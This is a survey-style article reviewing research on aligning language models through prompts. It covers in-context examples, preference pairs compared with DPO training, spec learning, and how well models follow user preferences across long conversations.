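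The system prompt mainly affected safety. With only the examples, the 7B model scored 4.17 for safety and 4.36 for helpfulness. Adding the system prompt raised safety to 5.00 and lowered helpfulness to 4.25. The 70B model showed no such trade-off.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the three example requests but replaced all three answers with ones from GPT-4. Only one of the requests was harmful. GPT-4's answer to it was entirely responsible: it advised against revenge and suggested talking to the friend. But it never said outright that it would not help, as URIAL's answer did. Finally, they inserted that one sentence of refusal into GPT-4's answer. The table gives the safety scores:

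| Answers in the examples | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4's | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4's, with the refusal sentence | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

With GPT-4's answers, 32 of the 7B model's 100 responses received the lowest safety score, compared with none before. The system prompt still included an instruction not to produce harmful content, but for the smaller models this did not make up for the missing refusal.

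The added sentence recovered about a quarter of the loss for the 7B model and nearly half for the 13B model. Something else must explain the rest. GPT-4's other two answers were also different, and the 7B model's responses to harmful requests became about three times as long. Still, one sentence in one example changed the safety score by more than helpfulness usually changes when the number of examples doubles. The 70B model was barely affected, and we can't infer much from these results about today's far more capable models.

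### The first ten tokens

Examples in the prompt have most of their effect at the start of an answer, which is also where a refusal usually comes. In *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities at each point of the same answer, with and without examples. The probabilities differed considerably over the first tokens and then became very similar. Zhao and colleagues found the same for URIAL on Mistral-7B, but the fine-tuned models they examined remained different from the base model throughout the answer.

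This doesn't mean that examples have no influence on the later parts of an answer. Both runs contained the same opening, and a good opening is itself evidence of what kind of answer should follow. It does suggest that, once the opening is in place, the model can continue without the examples. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the examples after ten tokens. In their full method, Progressive In-Context Alignment, they also copied over some of the model's internal activations at the markers between request and answer, which appeared to store what the examples had conveyed. The table shows how often a judge preferred the results to answers from an older GPT-3 model:

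| Base model | No examples | Examples throughout | Examples for ten tokens | Ten tokens plus activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.7% | 42.5% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 33.7% | 59.8% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.3% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 66.4% |

Answers were almost as good when the model had the examples for only the first ten tokens as when it had them throughout. The full method was about five times faster because the model no longer had to process a long prompt. It often failed when the request called for a list, because the examples affected the first tokens of every item, not just those of the whole answer.

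If examples mostly determine how an answer begins, that would help explain why their benefit levels off so early. Good answers begin in a limited number of ways, and a few examples may be enough to establish one. But the experiment used at most six examples, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

The safety scores in this study are hard to compare with those in other papers. Liu and colleagues used the same 200 harmful requests as Lin and colleagues, but Llama-2-7B scored 1.98 for safety with their own three examples, against 4.29 with URIAL's three. They also gave Mistral's official chat version a safety score of 2.00, while Lin and colleagues had reported 4.75. The two teams used different judges for safety and may have used different system prompts. Comparisons within each study are more reliable. In Liu and colleagues' study, the examples raised Llama-2-13B's safety score from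 1.86 to 4.09, but Llama-2-7B's only from 1.05 to 1.98.

### More recent base models

Most of these results come from Llama 2 and the first Mistral models, both from 2023. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) is the closest thing to a newer replication. Ponce and Etchegoyhen used base models from the Llama 3 and EuroLLM families, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, and increased the number of URIAL-style examples from 3 to 6, 12 and 24, keeping a third of them about safety. They used the same test requests as Lin and colleagues, in English and in translation, with GPT-4 as judge.

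Quality, the average of the five scores other than safety, usually peaked at 6 or 12 examples. In English, 12 was best for the two larger models. It narrowed the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version from 0.76 points to 0.48, and put EuroLLM 9B slightly ahead of its chat version. In Spanish, Llama's gap shrank from 0.68 with 3 examples to 0.37 with 12, then grew to 0.84 with 24. These peaks come earlier than the plateau at 20 to 30 examples that Zhao and colleagues found, perhaps because GPT-4 generated the extra examples and nobody selected them for quality. The smallest EuroLLM model broke down at 24 examples, probably because the prompt no longer fit in its 4,096-token context window.

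Safety often kept improving after quality stopped improving. In Spanish, Llama's safety score rose from 3.69 with three examples to 4.85 with twelve, close to the chat version's 4.93. The smallest Llama model lost quality after six examples, but its safety score in English rose from 3.51 with three examples to 4.26 with 24. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B. In both studies, the longer prompts also contained more examples of handling harmful requests, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from having more examples overall.

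The safety score also leaves little room to measure any benefit from adding more examples. In English, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.95 with no examples to 4.79 with just three. The score is based on responses to 200 openly harmful requests, so a model could score well and still comply with a determined attacker.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) help to explain why a short prompt achieves so much but still falls short of full training. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, they ask how much information one has to add to a model to reach a given score on a task. They define this as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs that work, whose lengths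 give an upper bound on it.

The tests covered maths, translation and instruction following, with base and further-trained versions of the recent open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Base models could reach strong scores, but getting the most out of them typically took megabytes to gigabytes of added information. After further training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. URIAL's prompt, by comparison, is only a few kilobytes of text. On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis is right that the ability is already in the base model, but bringing all of it out can take far more information than a few examples hold.

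### Models that already have the training

Almost everyone who uses a language model uses one that has had this further training. Good examples help these models much less, as the calculations in the previous section suggested, and can make them worse. When Zhao and colleagues gave URIAL to the chat version of Mistral-7B-v0.2, its score fell from 7.92 to 7.58 on first questions and from 7.18 to 6.48 on follow-ups. Adding more examples from SkillMix didn't help either.

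Newer studies agree, but they measure accuracy, mostly on maths and science problems. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), five reasoning models all became less accurate on both benchmarks when given worked solutions, and the decline grew with the number of examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models usually did best with no examples, and that examples mainly affected the format of their answers. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), human-written solutions lowered a maths model's accuracy from 83.8% to at most 74.1%. *FewMMBench* (2026) found that, on tasks with images and text, four or eight examples helped base models considerably but made little difference to instruction-tuned ones.

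Even very capable models still learn from examples when the task is unfamiliar. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three current commercial models on an artificial puzzle that requires tracking positions on a graph whose points are named after fruit. The models had to answer with little or no reasoning. They improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32. Examples might similarly help a model follow a company's unusual policy on what its assistant may discuss. Training has already made ordinary politeness and refusals of obvious crimes routine, so the finding does not extend to them.

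No published study seems to have measured how adding good examples changes the helpfulness or safety of 2026's leading models. The expectation that they would gain little on ordinary requests is based on one small chat model from 2023 and on tests of accuracy. There is even less evidence about safety, because the studies that found improvements with more examples all used base models.

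## Can preference pairs in the prompt replace preference training?

Good demonstrations add little to a model that already behaves well. But a company or a user may want something that general training did not provide, such as code that follows one team's standards. The usual method is to collect preference pairs, often a thousand or more, and train on them with DPO. Putting a few pairs in the prompt would take less work and leave the weights unchanged.

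A developer can put the preference pairs themselves in the prompt, or have a model summarize in writing what the pairs have in common and include only that summary. Researchers test both methods on judging tasks, where the model predicts which answer a person will prefer, and on writing tasks, where it produces a new answer that should suit the person. A model can do well on one kind of task and badly on the other.

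### Showing the model the pairs

*Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the simplest design. The prompt contains pairs of answers labelled "preferred" and "less preferred", followed by a new request and an instruction to write a preferred answer.

Most of the evidence, however, comes from using models to judge answers, and the early results were discouraging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) added a few example judgments to GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then gave the same verdict more often when the order of the two answers was swapped (77.5% of the time, up from 65.0%), but it agreed with human judges about as often as before. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, gave GPT-4o up to 128 examples and also found that its ratings became more consistent. However,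 GPT-4o was rating answers to school maths problems, and the study did not compare its ratings with human ones. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), adding one example for each possible rating, with a rating that human raters had agreed on, barely improved agreement with people, with a few exceptions.

Those studies aimed at a shared human standard, which the models had probably already learned. Examples should help more with predicting one person's choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and either chose one or declared themselves neutral. Four models then predicted each annotator's verdicts on new pairs, with one to eight of that annotator's earlier judgments in the prompt. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would be right a third of the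 time.

| Earlier judgments in the prompt | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

The gains are small and stop at about four examples. Accuracy was three to four points lower when the examples came from a different annotator, so the gains do reflect something about the individual annotator. But always guessing an annotator's most frequent verdict worked about as well as the models.

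Adding the annotators' spoken explanations of their choices helped more than adding more choices. The best setup the researchers recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. Adding logs of what each annotator clicked on and for how long made predictions worse than using the judgments alone.

### Whether models read the labels

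A preference pair is useful only if the model takes into account which answer the person chose. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt, but not the answers. The swapped labels describe a user with the opposite tastes, so a model that uses them should often change its prediction about a new pair. On average, only 14% of initially correct predictions changed.

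This test used reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Wang and colleagues trained them to use a user's earlier preference pairs. On one dataset, adding the pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but on new data the same model scored 53%, barely above chance. The researchers suspect that it had learned shortcuts, such as recognising a user from their earlier questions.

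They compared this with several alternatives, including a written summary of the user's preferences and two methods that adjust some of the model's weights for each user. These are the results for the smaller model on new pairs:

| What the model has about the user | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| The pairs in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
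| A written summary in the prompt | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Weights fine-tuned for the user | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Weights updated by the new method, P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT changes the weights slightly as the model reads each preference pair. When the labels were swapped, 78% of initially correct predictions changed. This is partly expected, because swapping the labels reverses the effect of each update. The accuracy gains are better evidence that the weight changes captured preferences that the prompt did not.

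But the two models had only 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and a larger one may follow the labels better. *P-GenRM* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to use a user's preference pairs. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one pair, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. So pairs in a prompt can help a model trained to use them, although here too the benefit levelled off early, after three pairs.

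### Writing for a person instead of judging for them

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and training unusually directly, using the same choices and the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, for both. The choices came from two questionnaires. One asked what a fantasy character would do in 64 situations, and the other asked which of four explanations a user preferred for each of 50 questions. GPT-4o simulated all the users.

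The prompted model was a poor judge of users' preferences. With all of a user's choices in its prompt, it picked the preferred explanation 26.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model trained on the same choices picked it 70.9% of the time. Thonet and colleagues attribute the prompted model's low score to the format, because it had to reply with the number of an answer, which is unlike the text it was trained to write.

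When the same model wrote new answers, the gap nearly disappeared. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each method's answer to one from the model with no information about the user:

| Method | Fantasy characters | Explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in the prompt | 73.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Choices in the prompt, user described first | 79.2% | 70.3% | 74.8% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 69.7% | 68.3% | 69.0% |
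| DPO | 74.9% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

In the second row, the model used the choices to write a description of the user before answering. This matched DPO on average, though prompting did better for the fantasy characters and DPO did better for the explanations. The simulated users had simple tastes, such as short, child-friendly and humorous explanations, which are easier to describe than the tastes of real people.

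A personal writing style is even harder to teach by prompting. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) used fewer than ten samples of a person's writing, either as demonstrations in the prompt or as training data. Their training method treats each sample as preferred to the model's own attempts and applies DPO to the resulting pairs. With Mistral 7B, the method's win rate was 33 percentage points higher than prompting's, and it was still 18 points higher when the prompted model was the much stronger GPT-4. In a direct comparison, providing writing samples was also about ten times as efficient for the person as providing preference pairs.

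### From pairs to written principles

Several of these results suggest that a model uses preferences better when someone has put them into words. The annotators in He and colleagues' study explained their own choices, and Thonet and colleagues' model described the user before answering. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) bases its method on this idea, turning a user's past choices into a written persona and adding only the most informative of the original examples. But the summaries in Wang and colleagues' table did slightly worse than the raw pairs, though again in very small models.

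The most systematic version began as a way to find out what is in a preference dataset. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the principles. Formally, they want the constitution *c* that solves

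maximise agreement(*p*, *p*_M(*c*)), with at most *n* principles in *c*

Here *p* is the set of original choices, and *p*_M(*c*) is the set of choices model M makes when it judges the same pairs by the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match.

Their algorithm has five steps. A model reads each pair and proposes principles that might explain the choice. The program groups principles with similar meanings, then keeps one at random from each group. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first answer, the second, or neither if the principle is irrelevant. Finally, the program drops principles that produce more incorrect votes than correct ones or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

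Plausible reasons for a choice are easy to propose, but many are wrong, so the testing was essential. Without it, constitutions did no better than random guessing on preferences that conflicted with the model's own.

Findeis and colleagues tested how much a constitution can convey, using human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset and a version with every choice reversed. With the ordinary choices, GPT-4o judged about as well without a constitution as with one. With the reversed choices, a constitution generated from 65 pairs raised its agreement from 27% to 66%. That fits the Bayesian account, in which evidence has the most effect where the starting probability is low. A constitution generated from 324 pairs raised agreement from 34% to 61%, so the larger set brought no visible gain. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed near chance on the reversed choices even with constitutions written by GPT-4o, which suggests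 that following unfamiliar principles takes a fairly capable model.

Agreement does not show that the people had these principles in mind, and quite different lists may explain the same choices equally well. The lists also include some principles that nobody would endorse. In two large datasets, the rule "choose the answer that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched the human choice in about 57% of the cases where it applied. DPO on the same data might teach a model to ramble without anyone noticing, but a developer who reads the rule in a constitution can delete it.

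### Spec learning, step by step

A constitution of this kind helps a model judge answers. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, adapted the method to make a model write better ones. Their starting material is a brief instruction from the user and about 20 preference pairs, and the product is a specification, or spec, of 150 to 300 words that serves as a system prompt. It takes four steps:

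1. **Propose.** A model reads the pairs and suggests rules that could explain why each chosen answer was better.
2. **Merge.** The program groups rules that mean nearly the same thing and removes duplicates.
3. **Test.** A model applies the rules to held-out pairs, seeing the two answers in both orders so that position doesn't matter. The program ranks the rules by how often they apply and how often they pick the chosen answer.
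4. **Write.** Another model turns the best rules into a system prompt.

Suppose each pair contains a short and a long answer to a question about storing food, and the user always chose the short one. The first step might produce the rules "answer in one sentence", "keep it brief" and "mention the fridge". The second would merge the first two rules. The third would drop the fridge rule if long answers in the held-out pairs mentioned fridges as often as short ones did. The fourth might produce a short description of an assistant that gives one-sentence answers about food storage.

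For the last step, Krishnan and colleagues compared a flowing description of an expert assistant with a numbered list of the same rules. With 20 randomly chosen pairs, answers written under the description won an average of 70% of comparisons with a DPO-trained model across five datasets, while answers written under the list won 47%. So the effect of preferences in the prompt depends on how they are worded, unlike that of preferences trained into the weights. Choosing the pairs by quality score instead of at random made the description do worse, but sometimes made the list do better.

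### The comparison with DPO

For the main experiment, Krishnan and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and seven datasets, ranging from secure code to psychotherapy. For each dataset, they compared three versions of the model: unmodified, given a spec based on 20 preference pairs, and trained with DPO on 1,000 pairs (900 for the smallest dataset). Another model, GLM-5.1, judged the versions' answers to up to 100 new requests, two at a time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first-named version won.

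| Dataset | Spec against unmodified | DPO against unmodified | Spec against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange questions | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Code correctness | 71% | 67% | 82% |
| Common misconceptions | 64% | 61% | 80% |
| Maths | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| Code security | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Psychotherapy | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| General helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Average | 70% | 71% | 75% |

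The last column seems to show 20 pairs clearly beating 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the other two columns. Against the unmodified model, the two methods did equally well on average. If each version had a single level of quality, as the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes, the spec should have beaten DPO about 49% of the time, but its actual win rate was 75%. For Stack Exchange, the expected rate is 44% and the actual rate is 83%. Random errors by the judge would pull win rates towards 50%, so they can't explain these gaps. Perhaps the judge weighed different qualities depending on which answers it was comparing.

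When Krishnan and colleagues tested the judge on samples of 20 to 40 pairs, it agreed with the datasets' own labels in only 60% to 75% of cases. It also gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the psychotherapy comparisons. No people rated the answers. The table also uses whichever of three proposing models did best on each dataset, which a developer could not know in advance. Using the same model for every dataset lowers the 75% average to between 69% and 71%.

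The safest conclusion is that, on tasks with a clear standard, a spec from 20 pairs improved this model about as much as a modest round of DPO did. But the experiment doesn't show how much of that improvement came from the pairs. A spec for code begins by telling the model that it is an expert Python developer, and the experiment did not test a well-written system prompt based on the brief instruction alone. It also did not test a prompt containing the 20 raw pairs.

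It also provides little evidence about replacing preference training altogether. The unmodified Qwen model was a trained assistant, so the spec was customising a model that could already follow detailed instructions. The 1,000 pairs are little training data compared with the roughly 260,000 used for Olmo 3. The researchers tried only one DPO recipe, which trained a small set of added weights, and did not tune it.

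### From 10 pairs to 50

Krishnan and colleagues also varied the number of pairs behind the spec, with DPO still using about 1,000. For these tests Gemma 4 31B both proposed the rules and judged the answers. The figures are again the spec's win rates against DPO:

| Pairs used for the spec | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven datasets | 64% | 63% | 65% | 58% | 62% | 62% |
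| Common misconceptions | 91% | 82% | 93% | 27% | 75% | 61% |
| General helpfulness | 40% | 37% | 29% | 52% | 33% | 30% |
| Average without common misconceptions | 59% | 60% | 60% | 63% | 60% | 63% |

The paper's text gives an average win rate of 66% for 10 pairs and 70% for 20, but those figures exclude maths and general helpfulness. Whether or not those two are included, the peak at 20 pairs comes from one dataset, the smallest of the seven, where the win rate fell from 93% to 27% when the number of pairs rose from 20 to 30. Without that dataset, the average hardly changes between 10 and 50 pairs. The swings within a single dataset suggest that which pairs are included and how the model words the result matter more than the number of pairs.

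In this experiment, as in several others, adding more preference data to a prompt soon stopped helping. A likely reason is that a narrow task has only a few rules to find, and 10 or 20 pairs reveal most of them. The context window can't be the reason in spec learning, because the final prompt is about the same length whether it comes from 10 pairs or 50.

### Why varied preferences resist a short list of rules

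General helpfulness is the exception in both tables. Its data come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between assistant answers, and the requests can be about anything. The spec won only 55% of comparisons with the unmodified model, which is not clearly better than chance, while DPO won 70%.

Whether the spec beats DPO in a direct comparison depends on the judge. GLM-5.1 picked the spec's answers over DPO's 58% of the time, while Gemma 4 did so 29% of the time. In both cases, Gemma proposed the rules from 20 pairs. GLM's figure could easily be chance. Its three verdicts on a request also formed a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) about a quarter of the time, as coin flips would. Krishnan and colleagues accept that the spec failed here, and the comparisons with the unmodified model support that conclusion.

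The problem is that some of the rules suit only certain requests. One of the six in the numbered-list version for this dataset is to give specific food recommendations and avoid non-food items. It presumably came from one or two conversations about food, and is useless for almost every other request. Another rule is to prefer direct answers to broad context or historical analysis, which may suit someone looking for a restaurant but not a student asking why a war began.

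A short list of rules can hardly capture varied preferences, because narrow rules rarely apply and broad ones are wrong for some requests. The broad rules that are nearly always right, such as being helpful and clear, describe what an instruction-tuned model already does. Adding conditions would improve the rules, but the list would then grow with the number of kinds of request.

Twenty pairs may not contain the information needed. If 2% of requests are about grief, the chance that a random set of 20 includes any of them is about 33%. A set of 1,000 would contain about 20. DPO can use those 20 to adjust the model's answers to grieving people and leave its other answers mostly alone, without anyone having to put the difference into words. Compiling the spec from more pairs did not reliably help. In the tests that Gemma 4 judged, the spec never won more than 52% of comparisons with DPO on this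 dataset at any size from 10 to 50 pairs.

Krishnan and colleagues suggest writing several specs for a mixed dataset, or a separate spec for each request, so that the food rule would appear only when someone asks about food. They have not built either.

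## Do models keep to a user's preferences in long conversations?

In most of the experiments so far, the examples or preferences came right before the request. In real conversations, a user may state a preference long before it becomes relevant. For example, they may say they dislike jazz, spend a week asking about spreadsheets and visas, and then ask what to do on a weekend in New Orleans. The remark about jazz is still in the context window, but thousands of unrelated tokens separate it from the question.

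### A preference stated once

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, use the jazz example to introduce PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. It covers 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics. Each preference appears in three versions: the user states it outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestions, or reveals it while talking about something else. The researchers chose questions to which a generic answer would probably violate the preference. They inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of real chatbot conversations on other subjects between the preference and the question. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers, and a manual check of 200 judgments found errors in 5%.

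After ten turns of unrelated conversation, or about 3,000 tokens, most models followed an outright statement less than 10% of the time. After 30 turns or more, they almost never did. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current assistants. They are still useful for showing what goes wrong, because the researchers also tried adding a reminder, a single sentence asking the model to consider the user's stated preferences. The table shows how often three of the stronger models followed preferences about restaurants:

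| Model | 3,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens, with reminder | 103,000 tokens | 103,000 tokens, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At 3,000 tokens, a one-sentence reminder raised Gemini's score from 7% to 91%, so Gemini could clearly find the preference but hadn't applied it without being asked. At 103,000 tokens, the same reminder didn't help Gemini or Claude, presumably because they could no longer find the preference. It still helped o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers.

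A multiple-choice version of the test supports the same conclusion. At 3,000 tokens and without a reminder, six older models picked the one option out of four that fit the user's preference 42% to 74% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording of the question indicated that a preference mattered, which was often enough for the models to choose correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also found that Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first preference more often when other preferences were spread through the conversation, even if they were on unrelated topics. Preferences that contradicted the one being tested helped too, as long as they came before it. The researchers suspect that repeatedly stating preferences makes the model attend more to preferences in general. So the effect of a long conversation can depend on whether it is filled with preferences or other material.

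### From 1,000 to 128,000 tokens

Newer models also lose accuracy as the context grows, although the tests differ too much to show how much models have improved. In *Long Context, Less Focus*, Gu (2026) gave models a long description of a user, including preferences and constraints, followed by a vague request. The model had to choose which of five fuller versions of the request best matched what the user wanted. Each wrong version either left out a key requirement, ignored the user's background, invented a detail or was badly put together. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of the models.

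| Model | 1K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.36 | 77.48 | 76.82 | 68.21 | 58.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.08 | 64.24 | 56.95 | 63.58 | 52.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.42 | 64.90 | 58.94 | 56.95 | 49.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.38 | 40.40 | 37.09 | 38.41 | 38.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.03 | 29.14 | 26.49 | 28.48 | 8.39 |

As the context grew from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each lost more than 17 points. Gu describes the decline as monotonic, meaning that scores never rise, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did better at 64,000 tokens than at 32,000. Each length from 64,000 tokens up had only 156 questions, so those scores are uncertain by about eight points either way. The overall fall is clear for the leading models, but the changes between one length and the next may be noise.

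It is less clear that the models were forgetting preferences. Among Gemini 3 Flash's wrong choices, the share that left out a key requirement fell from 74% at 1,000 tokens to 29% at 128,000, while the share that were badly structured rose from 16% to 48%. Multiplying these shares by the total error rate gives a rough estimate of how often the model made each error. It chose versions with a missing requirement on about 15% of questions at the short length and 12% at the long one, while its choices of badly structured versions rose from about 3% to 20%. A typical badly structured version asks for both a brief answer and exhaustive detail. A model can reject that without remembering anything about the user, so much of Gemini's decline looks like a general drop in performance rather than forgotten preferences.

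### Whether dilution is inevitable

Gu explains the decline through attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. An attention head gives every token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Suppose *m* of the *n* tokens in a prompt express the preference, and each gets on average *r* times the weight of an ordinary token. Their combined share of the attention is then about

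*mr* / (*mr* + *n* − *m*)

With *m* = 20 and *r* = 100, the preference gets about 50% of the attention in a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1.5% in a prompt of 128,000. More generally, Gu proves that if *m* stays fixed, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the prompt's length *n* grows. This describes precisely how dilution could happen, and it would apply to any short instruction in a long prompt.

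But the proof assumes that the scores don't change with the length of the prompt. Because the weights are exponentials, a small change in the scores changes the weights a lot. In the example, raising the scores of the 20 tokens by about 4.2 would bring their share at 128,000 tokens back to 50%. The proof also covers only one attention head, while a real model has many heads in many layers, and some may specialise in finding particular information.

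The PrefEval results suggest that models can make such adjustments. With a reminder, o1-preview did as well at 103,000 tokens as at 3,000. Zhao and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B to follow preferences despite up to ten turns of unrelated conversation. Afterward, the model followed preferences much better on topics absent from its training, including in conversations of up to 70 turns, and more of its attention went to the part of the prompt that held the preference. So training and prompting can counteract dilution, and Gu's theorem does not show that it is a fixed limit.

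### Length and distance

PrefEval usually put the preference at the start and the question at the end, so a longer conversation also meant a greater distance between the two. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, separated these factors. They invented 100 users with ten preferences each and wrote a history of conversations for every user. They then lengthened the histories with unrelated conversations, either by mixing them in among the user's own or by adding them at the end:

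| Context | Mixed in | Added at the end | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | none | none | 2K |
| Normal | 35K | none | 37K |
| Long | 70K | none | 72K |
| Very Long | 140K | none | 142K |
| Extended | 35K | 105K | 142K |

For each answer to an open question, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model was aware of the preference and whether the answer fitted it and was useful. Awareness and fit declined from the Simple context to the Very Long one, and again from Very Long to Extended, although those two are equally long. In the Extended context, at least 105,000 tokens separate every preference from the question, so distance matters as well as length.

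The decline was steepest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which were also the best at following preferences. Other models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had less room to decline because they made little use of preferences even in shorter contexts. A flat line on such a chart can therefore mean either that a model is robust or that it never followed the preference.

Scores also depended on how users expressed a preference. They were highest when the user stated it directly, and lower when it showed only in the tone of a remark or in what the user said about several experiences over time. The context tests used the last form, which is the hardest, so models may keep to directly stated preferences better than the results suggest.

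For GPT-5, a reminder recovered much of the loss at 142,000 tokens. It worked about as well as retrieval, in which a program searches the history for the five turns most similar to the question and shows them to the model. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked best. Guo and colleagues used invented users and ran each test only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

### Preferences that change

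In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) removed the irrelevant conversations in cases where a preference had changed, which should solve the problem if length and distance are its only causes. In one of their examples, a user who likes to discuss philosophy through probing questions becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never announces the change. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a model that relies on her original preference will answer in the wrong style, even if it remembers that preference perfectly.

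The benchmark contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has six months of conversations, about 163,000 tokens on average. The model chooses among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the replies usually fits the old preference. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without seeing the conversations. This makes the test hard and explains how a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing. Ten of the 25 models in the main comparison did so, and the best of the 25, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

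All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 points, so most of the difficulty affects unchanged preferences too. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies.

The strongest evidence comes from a smaller experiment on 200 questions with two newer models. The researchers kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference, which left a median of 5,300 tokens.

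| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Cutting about 97% of the text did not help either model, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. The models failed to infer the change from the relevant facts in the text, which is a different problem from dilution by irrelevant text.

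Retrieval lowered accuracy here, unlike with stated preferences. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when the model was given the ten turns that a keyword search ranked highest instead of the full history. The search found the conversation about the life event on 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it on 22.1%. A message about a new job doesn't resemble a question about being respected, so a search based on similarity misses it.

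It is unclear how far an assistant should go in guessing such changes. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about six preferences before and after events the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of the events substantially changed several of these preferences. An assistant that assumed new tastes after every new job would usually be wrong, and would often do better to ask. Still, people can answer most of the benchmark questions. When three annotators saw the old preference and what the user said about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions.

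### Preferences that depend on the situation

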